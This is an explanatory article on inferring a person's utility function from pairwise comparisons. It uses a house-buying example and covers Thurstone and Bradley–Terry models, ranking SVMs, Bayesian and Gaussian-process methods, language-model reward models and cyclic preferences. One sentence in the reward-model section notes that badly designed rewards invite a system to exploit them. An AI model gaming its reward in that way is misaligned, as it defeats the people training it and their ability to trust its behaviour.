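# Learning a person's utility function from pairwise comparisons

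## Preferences, utility functions and comparisons

A utility function gives every option a number, with higher numbers for the options a person prefers. Few people could write down their own, but most can say which of two options is better. Given enough of these answers, a program can work out a utility function that fits them. Psychologists began doing this by hand in the 1920s, and the same inference is now used in recommendation software, planning software and the training of large language models.

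Suppose an estate agent is helping a buyer choose among many houses, an example adapted from *Learning Modulo Theories for preference elicitation in hybrid domains* (Campigotto, Battiti and Passerini, 2015). The agent knows each house's price, whether it has a garden, the crime rate in the area, and the distances to the buyer's parents and to the nearest kindergarten. A very clear-headed buyer could provide a complete list of wishes, with a weight for each in case no house satisfies them all. Campigotto and colleagues consider it unrealistic to expect this, with good reason. People often learn what they want only when they see what is on offer, the full list would take more effort than most will spend, and it is hard to turn a liking for safe streets into a formula. So the agent, or a learning program in the agent's place, shows the buyer two houses, asks which is better, revises the guess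 about her taste, and shows her two more.

### Preferences, features and weights

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) describes a preference as a subjective comparative evaluation, meaning that it belongs to a particular person, concerns value rather than fact, and sets one option against another. Liking house A better than house B is a preference in this sense, but liking gardens is not. A comparison is a buyer's answer when someone asks her which of two houses is better, so it is evidence of her preference, though sometimes misleading.

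To get from answers about particular houses to a rule that covers houses the buyer has never seen, the learner needs a common description. A feature is a measurable property of an option, such as its price, or a condition that the option does or does not satisfy, such as having a garden (1 if it has one, 0 if not). A weight is the number saying how much a feature adds to utility or takes away from it. The usual form of the utility function is then a weighted sum:

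u(x) = w · ψ(x) = w₁ψ₁(x) + w₂ψ₂(x) + … + wₘψₘ(x)

Here x is a house, ψ(x) is the list of its m features, and w is the list of the buyer's weights. With invented figures for one buyer and three houses, the sum looks like this:

| Feature | Weight | House A | House B | House C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Price, in tens of thousands of euros | −1 | 25 | 28 | 22 |
| Garden | 4 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Crime rate below the city average | 6 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
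| Kilometres to parents | −0.5 | 4 | 6 | 8 |
| Kilometres to kindergarten | −1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| **Utility** | | **−23** | **−24** | **−26** |

The totals are negative only because price and distance count against a house. Adding 30 to each gives 7, 6 and 4, which are easier to handle and keep the houses in the same order. The weights work as exchange rates, so this buyer would pay up to €40,000 more for a garden and up to €5,000 more to live a kilometre nearer to her parents.

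A weighted sum is linear in the weights but need not be linear in the facts about the house, so it can represent the taste of someone who values a garden highly where there is no park and hardly at all where there is one. Campigotto and colleagues build features out of logical combinations, so that "a garden or a park nearby" can be a single condition with a single weight, as can "close to both the parents and the kindergarten". Allowing such combinations makes the list of candidate features very long.

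### When a utility function exists

A person's preferences don't always fit a utility function. For a finite list of options, a utility function exists exactly when the preferences are complete and transitive, a theorem that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) sets out. Completeness means that, of any two houses, the buyer finds at least one to be as good as the other. Transitivity means that if she finds A at least as good as B, and B at least as good as C, then she finds A at least as good as C. When both conditions hold, we can construct a utility function by lining the houses up from worst to best, putting ties in the same place, and numbering the places.

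Price and distance vary continuously, though, so there are infinitely many possible houses, and being able to rank them no longer guarantees a utility function. The economist Gérard Debreu proved in 1954 that a continuous utility function exists if and only if the preferences are continuous, a result he restated in his Nobel lecture, *Economic Theory in the Mathematical Mode* (Debreu, 1984). Continuity concerns any series of pairs of houses that gets closer and closer to some final pair. If the buyer finds the first house at least as good as the second in every pair of the series, she must also do so in the final pair.

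A buyer fails this test if she always takes the house with the lower crime rate, however small the difference, and compares prices only when the crime rates are exactly equal. Her preferences are complete and transitive, but no utility function, continuous or not, can represent them. Each possible crime rate would need its own interval of utility values to accommodate the different prices, and the number line cannot hold that many non-overlapping intervals.

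Debreu's theorem shows that a utility function exists, but writing that function as a weighted sum requires further conditions. In the same lecture, Debreu examined when preferences over a list of attributes fit a sum with one term per attribute. They must satisfy independence, which means that how the buyer trades some attributes against each other does not depend on the level of the rest. The buyer who wants a garden only where there is no park violates this condition, and using the combined feature "a garden or a park nearby" is one way to make a sum fit.

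Real people may not satisfy even the two basic conditions, completeness and transitivity. Preferences can look complete partly because of how the question is asked. If a program shows a buyer two houses and accepts only "A" or "B", she has to pick one even if she has no view, and the record looks the same as if she had one. The problems with transitivity are better known. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a row of 1,000 cups of coffee, each with one more grain of sugar than the last. A drinker who can't taste the difference between neighbouring cups is indifferent between them, but still clearly prefers the first cup to the last. The classic defence of transitivity is that circular preferences cost money. If a stamp collector prefers stamp A to B, B to C and C to A, and will pay ten cents for each improvement, a dealer can sell her the same three stamps for ever. This gives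 people a reason to avoid circular preferences, but it is little evidence that house buyers actually do.

### Ordinal and cardinal information

The buyer's utilities of 7, 6 and 4 put A above B and B above C, and utilities of 700, 6 and 5 would do the same. Any increasing transformation of a utility function, meaning any change to the numbers that keeps their order, leaves every comparison between two houses unchanged. These comparisons give ordinal information, which is only the order of the options. Cardinal information also includes how far apart the options are, for instance that the step from C to B is twice the step from B to A.

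Economists once assumed that differences in utility were meaningful, because they thought of utility as a quantity of pleasure. Vilfredo Pareto objected in the early 1900s that nobody could measure this quantity accurately, and in the 1930s John Hicks and Roy Allen argued for dropping cardinal utility altogether. Dropping it makes little difference when a shopper chooses among known goods, but it becomes a serious loss when the outcome is uncertain.

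Suppose the buyer can either take house B today or bid for A, and if the bid fails, only C will be left. If her utilities for A, B and C are 7, 6 and 4 and the bid has an even chance of success, its expected utility is 5.5, so she should take B. If her utility for A were 12 instead, she would still rank the houses in the same order, but the bid's expected utility would be 8 and she should make it. An ordinal utility function is therefore not enough to decide between gambles.

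In their 1944 book on game theory, John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern turned this problem into a method of measurement, as the philosopher Frank Ramsey had done before them. An interviewer asks the buyer what chance of success would make the bid exactly as good to her as taking B. If she says two in three, then B lies two thirds of the way up from C to A, as 6 does between 4 and 7. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem adds two conditions to completeness and transitivity. First, some mixture of the best and worst options is always exactly as good as the one in between. Second, mixing two options with the same third prospect, in the same proportion, never reverses the preference between them. A person who meets all four conditions chooses as if maximising the average of a utility function, which is fixed except for its zero point and unit, like a temperature scale. As the Stanford Encyclopedia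 of Philosophy notes, even this scale does not allow comparisons between one person's utilities and another's.

So comparisons can yield cardinal information if the options include gambles. Plain comparisons between houses, answered without error, give the learner only inequalities.

### Why answers conflict

People make errors when they answer. The buyer may give different answers if she is asked to compare A and B on Monday and again on Friday. Campigotto and colleagues attribute this to lapses of attention, fatigue as the number of questions grows, and the difficulty of judging two houses that are nearly alike or that are both far from what she wants.

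In 1927 the Chicago psychologist Louis Thurstone made such conflicts the basis of a measuring scale. In *A Law of Comparative Judgment*, he considered an observer who repeatedly compares the same pairs of grey papers, lifted weights or handwriting samples. He supposed that the observer's impression of each sample fluctuates around a most common value, and that the observer picks whichever sample makes the better impression on each occasion. This is a random utility model, in which each option has a true utility and the person compares true utilities plus random noise. The person therefore usually, but not always, chooses the better option.

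If the noise follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ, independently for each option, the chance that the buyer picks A over B is

P(A over B) = Φ( (u(A) − u(B)) / (√2 σ) )

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve lying below z. Set σ to 1 and the buyer with utilities 7, 6 and 4 picks A over B about 76% of the time, B over C 92% and A over C 98%. If each question brings fresh noise, her three answers will run in a circle about three times in a hundred, although her underlying utilities are perfectly orderly. The example also contains the germ of Thurstone's scale. The closer two options are, the more often the answers conflict, so the frequency of conflict is a clue to distance.

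That clue is only as reliable as the assumptions about the noise. Thurstone's full law lets the amount of noise differ between samples and lets the two impressions be correlated, since a judge in a generous mood will overrate both. The formula above is his simplest case, which assumes equal and uncorrelated noise. He thought it fit for "rather coarse scaling", and he called the scale itself "at best an artificial construct".

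Conflicting answers are not always noise. A buyer may discover at the fifth house that she cannot stand a long walk to the kindergarten, and her later answers will then contradict her earlier ones. Preferences can also form a cycle that persists however often the questions are repeated. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a person choosing among three boxes of Christmas ornaments, each holding a red, a green and a blue ball. She prefers box 1 to box 2 for its red ball, box 2 to box 3 for its green ball, and box 3 to box 1 for its blue ball, and in each pair she finds the other colours equally attractive. Under a random utility model with one fixed utility per box, such a cycle can only be explained as chance.

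### From handwriting to language models

Thurstone soon applied the method, first used on physical stimuli, to likes and dislikes, beginning with preferences among nationalities. In 1952 the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published the version that most programs now use. In the Bradley–Terry model, the probability of a choice is the logistic function of the utility difference. This function is an S-shaped curve that, suitably scaled, stays within about 0.01 of Thurstone's. Few people had noticed when the mathematician Ernst Zermelo found the same model in the 1920s while ranking chess players from unfinished tournaments.

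Computer scientists later took up the subject for decision support and called it preference elicitation. Thurstone's observers could compare the same few pairs hundreds of times, but a customer faced with a catalogue of thousands of options will answer perhaps a few dozen questions and expects each new one within seconds. Researchers therefore turned to which questions to ask and what a program should recommend while the customer's utility function is still uncertain. Some methods keep every set of weights consistent with the answers so far and choose the option whose worst case is least bad. Others assign a probability to each set of weights and choose the option with the highest expected utility.

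Developers of language models use the method on a much larger scale. People see two replies to the same request and mark the better one, and developers train a neural network to give the preferred reply the higher number. This network, called a reward model, is a utility function with millions or billions of adjustable parameters instead of a short list of weights. Developers then train the language model to produce replies that the reward model rates highly. *Machine Learning from Human Preferences* (Truong, Haupt and Koyejo, 2025), a Stanford textbook, traces the Bradley–Terry model through reward modelling, chess ratings and direct preference optimisation, a technique that trains the language model on the comparisons without a separate reward model. Developers usually pool the answers of many people, so the learned utility function may not be that of any particular person.

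### Two aims for the learner

The estate agent wants to sell the buyer one house. If she prefers house A to every other house available, the agent doesn't need to know whether she prefers B to C, and she may never have decided. Campigotto and colleagues call finding the best option "learning to optimize" and distinguish it from learning the whole utility function accurately. Learning the whole function matters when it will be used for more than the current choice. For example, A may sell before the buyer can sign, new houses may keep coming onto the market, she may have to weigh a risky bid, or another system may be trained on the learned function.

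Finding a person's best option and learning their whole utility function call for different designs, including different questions. Comparisons are enough to find the best option, but someone who wants the whole function also needs to know how far apart the options are in utility, and may be tempted to ask directly for scores, such as 7 out of 10 for house A.

Another choice is whether to force most of the learned weights to zero. In their simulated housing task, Campigotto and colleagues start from 40 simple conditions and allow any conjunction of up to three of them, which makes 10,700 candidate features. A few dozen answers cannot determine that many weights. Setting nearly all of them to zero makes the problem manageable but may remove a feature the buyer cares about.

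The last is which houses the learned utility function should be accurate for. A learner that asks only about attractive houses wastes little of the buyer's time. But if every house it shows her has a low crime rate, her answers give no information about how much a high crime rate would bother her.

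## How a set of comparisons becomes a utility function

The estate agent asked the buyer two questions, and she said that house A is better than house B and that house B is better than house C. The program has the features of all three houses, but only these two answers from which to learn her weights.

### Difference vectors

If the buyer's utility is a weighted sum of features, she prefers A to B exactly when w · ψ(A) is greater than w · ψ(B). Moving both terms to one side gives

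w · (ψ(A) − ψ(B)) > 0

The expression in brackets is a difference vector, meaning the features of the preferred option minus those of the rejected one. Her two answers produce these:

| Feature | A minus B | B minus C |
|---|---|---|
| Price, in tens of thousands of euros | −3 | 6 |
| Garden | −1 | 0 |
| Crime rate below the city average | 0 | 1 |
| Kilometres to parents | −2 | −2 |
| Kilometres to kindergarten | −1 | −1 |

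With this buyer's true weights of −1, 4, 6, −0.5 and −1, the weighted sums come to 1 and 2, which are the utility gaps between the houses. The program isn't given those weights and can use only the fact that both sums should be positive if she made no mistake.

The buyer's answers don't determine every weight. A and B both have low crime, so the crime entry is 0 and her choice between them gives no information about that weight. Her answers also can't separate the weights for the two distances, because each of the three houses is exactly twice as far from her parents as from the kindergarten. If the program adds 1 to the weight for parents and subtracts 2 from the weight for the kindergarten, every sum stays the same. More comparisons of these three houses won't help, so the agent has to find a house where the ratio of the two distances is different.

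Finding weights that make such sums positive is a classification problem. A simple spam filter, for example, multiplies the features of an email by weights, adds up the results and checks whether the total is positive. Here the program trains a classifier on the vector A minus B with the label "yes" and B minus A with the label "no". The weights that classify these vectors correctly are the weights of the utility function. Joachims used this equivalence in *Optimizing Search Engines using Clickthrough Data* (2002) to adapt existing classification software to ranking.

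An ordinary classifier also adds a constant to the sum. A preference learner normally leaves it out, since swapping the two houses should reverse the answer. The constant is worth keeping if people tend to favour whichever option they see first. *The existence of maximum likelihood estimates in the Bradley-Terry model* (Butler and Whelan, 2000) describes this order effect in taste tests and treats home advantage in sport the same way.

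The method also works for options with no useful features. Each option then gets its own feature, equal to 1 for that option and 0 for all others, and the feature's weight is the option's utility.

Often no set of weights fits every answer, because the buyer made a mistake or because the features leave out something she cares about. Joachims notes that finding the weights that get the fewest answers wrong is NP-hard, so no known method solves every large case quickly. Practical methods instead give each answer a penalty that falls as w · d rises, where d is the difference vector, and they differ mainly in the shape of that penalty.

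### Maximum likelihood

Under the Bradley–Terry model, the probability that the buyer gives the answer with difference vector d is

P = 1 / (1 + e^(−w · d))

The likelihood of a set of weights is the probability of all her answers under the model, which is the product of these terms. Maximum likelihood estimation picks the weights that maximize it. Programs instead minimize the negative logarithm of the likelihood, which turns the product into a sum. Each answer contributes ln(1 + e^(−w · d)) to the sum, and this term is called the logistic loss.

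The program finds the best weights by starting from any values and improving them in small steps. Suppose the current weights give A a 90% chance against B. If the buyer picks A, the program moves the weights a little in the direction A minus B, scaled by 0.1. If she picks B, it moves them in the opposite direction, scaled by 0.9. The lecture slides for *Machine Learning from Human Preferences* summarize this as surprise driving the learning, and note that Elo chess ratings follow the same rule, with one step after each game. The log-likelihood is concave, so the search can't get stuck at a local maximum that is lower than the global one.

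Thurstone's model replaces the logistic curve with his bell-curve function Φ. The procedure is otherwise the same, and the models differ only in their assumptions about noise. The Stanford textbook derives the logistic curve from noise with a Gumbel distribution, which has a longer tail on the high side.

Suppose the buyer answers the same questions many times, with fresh noise each time, and picks A over B in 75% of trials and B over C in 75%. Under Bradley–Terry, the utility gap is the logarithm of the odds. The odds here are 3 to 1, so each gap is ln 3, or 1.10. Gaps add, so A's utility is 2.20 above C's. That corresponds to odds of 9 to 1, so the buyer should pick A over C 90% of the time. Under Thurstone's model, picking one option 75% of the time means a gap of 0.674 standard deviations of the noise in the difference. The gap between A and C is twice that, or 1.349, so the buyer should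 pick A over C about 91% of the time.

Both models predict how A would fare against C, a pair the buyer has never seen together, and their predictions are nearly equal. The agent would need almost 3,000 trials of A against C to tell the two predictions apart with reasonable confidence. The predictions differ more for houses that are further apart in the ranking. In a chain of five houses, each beating the next 75% of the time, Bradley–Terry gives the bottom house one chance in 82 of beating the top one, and Thurstone's model gives it one in 287.

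If the agent does test A against C, the result may not match the prediction. For example, in 20 trials of each pair, A might beat B 15 times, B might beat C 15 times, and A might beat C only 16 times instead of the predicted 18. The Bradley–Terry fit spreads the disagreement over all three pairs by setting the gaps between neighbours to 0.86, which predicts 70% for A over B and for B over C, and 85% for A over C. Each option's expected number of wins under the fitted model always equals its actual number, a result that Butler and Whelan credit to Stephen Fienberg. Here, A won 31 of its 40 trials, and the model predicts 14 wins against B and 17 against C.

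### The zero point and the scale

These formulas use only the differences between utilities. Adding 30 to every house's utility changes no probability, so the answers cannot determine a zero point, and programs set one by convention, for instance by making the utilities sum to zero. If the agent compares flats only with flats and houses only with houses, each group has its own zero point, and a flat's utility cannot be compared with a house's unless the two groups share features. With shared features, a weight for gardens learned from houses also applies to flats.

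The scale of the utilities is also undetermined unless the programmer fixes the noise level. The version of the Bradley–Terry model in the lecture slides *Learning From Humans* multiplies every utility by a factor β, which is high for a careful person and low for a careless one. Since β and the weights appear only as a product, a careful buyer with mild tastes can give the same pattern of answers as a careless buyer with strong ones. Setting β to 1, or Thurstone's σ to 1, fixes the scale by making noise the unit of measurement. A utility gap of 1.10 then means 1.10 units of noise, which is not necessarily the same as strength of preference.

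As with von Neumann and Morgenstern's scale, the choice of zero point and unit affects neither the order of the houses nor decisions between gambles.

### Why consistent answers send the estimate to infinity

The buyer in the example contradicted herself a quarter of the time, which kept her fitted utilities finite. A real customer usually answers each question once. Suppose she says that A beats B, B beats C and A beats C. Utilities of 7, 6 and 4 give these answers probabilities of 73%, 88% and 95%, so the likelihood of all three is 61%. Doubling the utilities raises it to 86%, and multiplying them by ten raises it to 99.995%. Larger multiples keep raising the likelihood toward 100% without reaching it, so the estimates grow without bound.

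Finite estimates exist exactly when, however the options are divided into two groups, each group won at least one comparison against the other. Lester Ford found this condition in 1957, and Butler and Whelan also give it. A single undefeated house breaks it, which is a problem for an estate agent trying to find the house that beats all the others. As *Generalized Results for the Existence and Consistency of the MLE* (2021) notes, the likelihood is then highest when that house's score is infinite.

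When the program learns weights for features, the estimated weights grow without limit if some set of weights fits every answer. Such a fit is almost certain when there are more features than answers, as there would be with Campigotto and colleagues' 10,700 candidate features and a few dozen answers.

There are several ways out. Butler and Whelan assign a probability of 1 to the outcomes that cause the trouble and estimate the rest as usual. Yan (2014), in *Ranking in the generalized Bradley-Terry models when the strong connection condition fails*, adds a small perturbation ε and finds in simulations that its size hardly affects the ranking. The most common remedy in machine learning is to subtract a penalty from the log-likelihood:

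(λ/2)(w₁² + w₂² + … + wₘ²)

Beyond some point, larger weights now cost more than they gain. (A 1-norm penalty, which uses absolute values instead of squares, pushes many weights to exactly zero.)

The penalty keeps the estimate finite but also determines its size. Suppose the buyer has only said that she prefers house A to house B, and the program fits a separate utility for each house. With λ at 1, the fitted gap between the utilities is 0.67 and the predicted chance that she would pick A again is 66%. With λ at 0.1, the same answer gives a gap of 2.13 and a chance of 89%. When her answers are consistent, they show which house she prefers, but the size of the fitted gap depends on the λ the programmer chose.

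Programmers can choose λ by cross-validation, in which they hide some comparisons, fit the model to the rest, and keep the value of λ that best predicts the hidden ones. This works well with tens of thousands of comparisons, but a few dozen give only a rough idea of the best value.

### The ranking support vector machine

Joachims wanted to learn from people who use search engines, who rarely fill in questionnaires but do click on links. If a user clicks on the first, third and seventh results, she has probably looked at the second and passed over it. He therefore counts the third result as better than the second, and the seventh as better than the second, fourth, fifth and sixth. Each of these comparisons gives a difference vector, with features such as the number of words that the page shares with the search. The ranking support vector machine then solves this problem:

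minimise ½ w · w + C (ξ₁ + ξ₂ + … + ξₙ)

subject to w · dᵢ ≥ 1 − ξᵢ and ξᵢ ≥ 0 for every answer i

Without the terms in ξ, the preferred option must beat the rejected one by at least 1. Any weights that get every answer right can meet this constraint if scaled up enough, so the 1 only sets a unit. Among the weights that meet it, the program chooses those with the smallest sum of squares. This is the same as choosing the direction in feature space that maximizes the margin, which is the smallest separation along that direction between the two options in any compared pair. A wide margin makes small changes in the features less likely to reverse an answer.

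The number ξᵢ is the slack, the amount by which answer i falls short of the required 1. An answer with w · d = 0.4 has a slack of 0.6, and one with w · d = −2, which the weights get wrong, has a slack of 3. The constant C sets how heavily slack is penalized. A large C pushes the weights to fit every answer, while a small C allows some errors in exchange for a wider margin. The squared term keeps the weights from growing without limit when the answers are consistent, as the squared penalty does in maximum likelihood.

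With C at 1, the buyer's two answers lead to the following weights:

| Feature | True weight | Learned weight |
|---|---|---|
| Price, in tens of thousands of euros | −1 | 0.01 |
| Garden | 4 | −0.12 |
| Crime rate below the city average | 6 | 0.06 |
| Kilometres to parents | −0.5 | −0.36 |
| Kilometres to kindergarten | −1 | −0.18 |

The learned weights fit both answers perfectly but badly misrepresent her taste. In both pairs she picked the house nearer to her parents and the kindergarten, so distance alone can almost fully explain her answers. If the agent found a copy of house A with a garden at no extra cost, the learned function would rank it below A. The weights also depend on the units, because the penalty applies to the numbers as written. Writing prices in euros instead of tens of thousands of euros would change the weights, so programmers usually rescale the features first.

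The learned weights equal 0.119 times the vector A minus B plus 0.061 times the vector B minus C. Joachims shows that the solution is always a weighted sum of such differences. The program can therefore compute a new house's utility using only its similarity to the houses the buyer has already compared, measured by multiplying each feature of one house by the same feature of the other and adding up the results. A programmer can replace this measure of similarity with another, called a kernel, to get a non-linear utility function without writing out any new features. In Joachims's experiment, which used the linear version, a couple of hundred training examples were enough to beat Google's rankings for a particular group of users.

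The table compares the loss for a single answer across models. The Thurstone column uses noise with a standard deviation of 1.7 to match the logistic curve.

| w · d | Bradley–Terry | Thurstone | Support vector machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| −4 (badly wrong) | 4.02 | 4.68 | 5 |
| −1 | 1.31 | 1.28 | 2 |
| 0 | 0.69 | 0.69 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.31 | 0.33 | 0 |
| 4 (clearly right) | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0 |

An answer that the support vector machine already gets right by a margin of 1 or more adds no loss and has no further influence on the weights. Under the other two models, every answer continues to influence the weights, though less as the margin grows. For answers that are badly wrong, Thurstone's loss grows roughly with the square of the error, while the other two grow linearly, so a single accidental answer can distort a Thurstone fit more. The support vector machine gives no probabilities, which is a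 drawback for anyone who wants to know how certain its predictions are.

### Bayesian updating

After two answers, many different lists of weights remain plausible, which a single best estimate doesn't show. The Bayesian approach instead gives every possible list a probability, starting with a prior set before the buyer has answered anything. After each answer, the program multiplies each list's probability by the chance that a buyer with those weights would have given that answer, then rescales the probabilities to add up to 1, which gives the posterior.

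Suppose the agent is unsure only about the garden, and thinks it equally likely that the buyer gives it a weight of 4 or doesn't care about it. If she loves gardens, the utility gap between A and B is 1, and Bradley–Terry gives her a 73% chance of picking A. If she doesn't care, the gap is 5 and the chance is 99%. When she picks A, the probability that she loves gardens drops only from 50% to 42%, because she was likely to pick A either way. If she had picked B, it would have risen to 98%.

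When there are many weights and each can take any value, adding up all the possibilities takes too much computation. Programs instead draw samples from the posterior, often with the Metropolis–Hastings algorithm, which takes a random walk through the lists of weights. At each step, it proposes a small change to the current list. It always accepts the change if the new list is more probable. Otherwise, it accepts with a chance equal to the new list's probability divided by the old one's. After many steps, the time spent in each region is proportional to that region's posterior probability. If 700 out of 1,000 sampled lists put house A above a new house D, the estimated chance that she prefers A is 70%.

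A bell-shaped prior centred on zero, with variance 1/λ, has the same effect as the squared penalty, because the most probable weights given the buyer's answers are then the ones that maximise the penalised likelihood. This is why the posterior stays well behaved even when her answers are perfectly consistent, though the estimated size of her utilities still depends on the prior.

A weighted sum also works only if someone thinks of the right features. Suppose the buyer likes larger houses up to about 150 square metres but dislikes anything bigger, because of the cleaning. A single weight on floor area can't represent this, and a programmer who doesn't anticipate the preference won't add a feature that can. In 2005 Wei Chu and Zoubin Ghahramani avoided this problem by applying Gaussian processes to comparisons, which puts the prior on whole utility functions instead of on weights. The programmer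 only specifies how strongly the utilities of any two options should correlate, and normally makes the correlation stronger for more similar options. If the utilities of two houses have a correlation of 0.9, learning that one house has a utility of 1 raises the expected utility of the other from 0 to 0.9, compared with only 0.1 if the correlation is 0.1.

Since comparisons don't reveal utilities directly, the posterior has no simple formula. A common shortcut is the Laplace approximation, which finds the most probable utilities for the houses the buyer has seen and fits a bell curve around that peak, making it narrow where the probability falls away steeply. The computing time grows with the cube of the number of different options, so the plain method is practical for an estate agent but not for millions of chatbot replies. The uncertainty is rightly widest for houses unlike any she has compared,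 where the estimate falls back on the prior and the method provides little information.

### The same loss in a reward model

Reinforcement learning trains a system by trial and error to collect as much reward as possible. As Yu, Wan and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, point out, many real tasks come without a ready-made reward, and badly designed ones invite the system to exploit them. Comparisons offer a way to learn the reward. If a person prefers the reply y⁺ to the reply y⁻ as an answer to the request x, the training of a reward model r minimises

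−ln σ( r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻) )

averaged over all the comparisons, where σ now stands for the logistic function. This is the Bradley–Terry loss from the housing example. If the network gives both replies the same reward, the loss is 0.69. Raising the preferred reply 2 points above the other cuts it to 0.13.

*Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a reward model in which a language model turns the request and the reply into a long list of numbers, and a final layer takes a weighted sum of them. The reward is therefore still w · ψ, but training now adjusts the features ψ as well as the weights w. Nobody has to decide in advance that politeness or accuracy should be a feature, but it is also impossible to tell from the learned weights what the network has picked up.

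The problems with the zero point and infinite estimates also arise here, in different forms. People normally compare replies to the same request, so each request has its own zero point. A reply to one request with a reward of 3 isn't necessarily better than a reply to another with a reward of 1. A large enough network can also fit every training comparison and then keep lowering the loss by scaling up its rewards. To limit this growth, Huang and colleagues keep rewards within a fixed range. Another precaution is to stop training when predictions on held-out comparisons no longer improve.

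Direct preference optimisation uses the same loss but sets the reward of a reply to β log(p/p₀), where p is the reply's probability under the model being trained and p₀ is its probability under the starting model. Lowering the loss then directly makes the preferred replies more likely.

### When answers go round in a circle

Each of these methods always produces a utility function, even when none fits the buyer's choices. Suppose she picks house A over B, B over C and C over A, each in 75% of trials. If each pair has the same number of trials, the best Bradley–Terry fit gives all three houses the same utility and predicts a 50% chance of either choice in every pair.

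*Inferring utility functions*, an Alignment Forum post on locally non-transitive preferences, looks at a milder case, in which most answers are orderly but some form a loop. The author trained a small neural network with the logistic loss on comparisons between items in a list. When the answers were clean, the network learned utilities that rose in roughly equal steps. When 10% of the answers were random, it still recovered the right order. When the answers contained a loop, it recovered a reasonable approximation, but the utilities near the loop were pushed closer together. The author finds this promising, since options a person can't reliably tell apart may well be close in utility.

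That reading is fair if the loop comes from confusion, but it doesn't fit the collector of Christmas ornaments, who had a clear reason for each of her three choices. The equal steps in the clean case also shouldn't be taken as a discovery about utility, because clean answers push the gaps towards infinity, so the spacing depends on the network and on when training stopped.

A commenter on the post pointed to a more exact tool, the Hodge decomposition, which *Statistical ranking and combinatorial Hodge theory* (2008) brought to ranking data. It splits the log odds for each pair, such as 1.10 for a 75% success rate, in exactly one way into a utility part and a cyclic part. The utility part is the difference between the two options' utilities. In the cyclic part, each option's gains against some rivals cancel its losses against others. If all pairs have equal numbers of trials, an option's utility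 is the average of its log odds against every option, counting 0 for itself, which takes a few seconds to calculate.

In the trials where A beat B 75% of the time, B beat C 75% and A beat C 80%, the log odds are 1.10, 1.10 and 1.39. The averages give utilities of 0.83 for A, 0 for B and −0.83 for C, which account for 0.83, 0.83 and 1.66 of the log odds. The remainder is a cycle of 0.27 that favours A over B, B over C and C over A. *Attention Limited Reward Learning* (Xing, 2026) proves that a utility function fits the choice probabilities exactly only if the log odds sum to zero around every cycle, and that for near-even choices the Bradley–Terry fit is approximately the part of the log odds that the utilities account for. Here the sum is 0.81, so no utility function fits exactly, but the maximum likelihood gap between neighbouring options is 0.86, close to the 0.83 from the averages.

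This buyer's preferences are transitive, A over B over C, but her answers still have a cyclic part. Singh and Davidov (2026) point out in *Testing for lack of fit in paired comparison data* that, in general, preferences become intransitive only when the cyclic part dominates the utility part.

A cyclic part can distort the fitted ranking even when the preferences themselves contain no cycle. Xing constructs a case in which, in round numbers, A beats B in 60 of 100 trials, A beats C in 60 of 100, and B beats C in 88 of 100. The buyer prefers A to each of the other houses in a majority of trials. But with equal numbers of trials per pair, a Bradley–Terry fit ranks the options by total wins, so it puts B first, with 128 wins to A's 120. More trials wouldn't help, because the error comes from assigning each house a single utility when the answers don't fit that model. An agent who wants only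 the best house would do better here to use the individual pairings than the fitted function.

When the preferences really do form a cycle, there are two simple ways to repair them. Another commenter on the Alignment Forum post imagines someone who prefers vanilla ice cream to chocolate, chocolate to mint and mint to vanilla, and who visits a rationality coach. One kind of coach uses the Hodge decomposition and tells her to treat the three flavours as equally good. The other kind tries to preserve as many of her preferences as possible, and tells her to reverse one and keep the other two. Without more information, the choice of which to reverse is arbitrary. Finding the order that contradicts the fewest preferences is also NP-hard in general, while the decomposition only requires solving a set of linear equations. A later post, *Resolving von Neumann-Morgenstern Inconsistent Preferences*,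 considers both repairs and reports no satisfactory way to extend them to preferences over gambles.

How much this matters depends on the size of the cyclic part in practice. Xing measured it in Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote between the answers of two language models. Across 15,001 votes on 74 pairs of models, the cyclic part made up 4.2% of the squared log odds, compared with the 2.5% that sampling noise alone would produce on average. The excess is real but small, and it comes from pooled votes, which can contain cycles that no single voter has. Evidence about individuals gives more reason to doubt the standard models. *Identifying nontransitive preferences* combines response times with choice frequencies to separate noise from genuine preference, and finds that a substantial proportion of the transitivity violations in two datasets are genuine.

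Some researchers therefore keep the cyclic part in the model. *Learning Inconsistent Preferences with Gaussian Processes* (Chau, Gonzalez and Sejdinovic, 2022) extends Chu and Ghahramani's method to preferences that no utility function can represent. Huang and colleagues add a second term to the ordinary reward gap. This term depends on both replies together and changes sign when they swap places. With one small language model, adding it raised the score on RewardBench 2, a test of reward models, by 1.23%. Such models can predict a person's answers better, but a program that has to recommend one house from a cycle still needs some rule for choosing.

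One reader of the Alignment Forum post doubted that fitting a utility function to highly inconsistent preferences is the right goal, and suggested that an AI system might point out the inconsistencies and ask the person to resolve them. An estate agent can easily do that by showing the buyer the three houses together and asking which one she would take.

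## The case for learning just enough to find the best option

If the agent has 100 houses and no list of features, finding the buyer's favourite takes at least 99 comparisons, because every other house has to lose at least once. No method can guarantee a full ranking with fewer than 525, even if she never makes a mistake. Features bring both numbers down, since the agent can learn about other gardens from an answer about one. But finding the best house never needs more answers than ranking them all, and usually needs far fewer.

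This saving matters to Campigotto and colleagues, who argue for "learning to optimize" partly because the buyer's patience is limited. Pommeranz, Broekens and colleagues found some evidence for this in studies with real users, which confirmed that people don't want to make an extra effort where it seems unnecessary. Campigotto and colleagues add that people will probably find a program useless or annoying if it keeps asking them to rank poor options. They cite *Real-time Multiattribute Bayesian Preference Elicitation with Pairwise Comparison Queries* (2010), in which Guo and Sanner expect users to think little of a program that asks many uninformative questions. That is plausible, but neither Campigotto and colleagues nor Guo and Sanner measured how users react.

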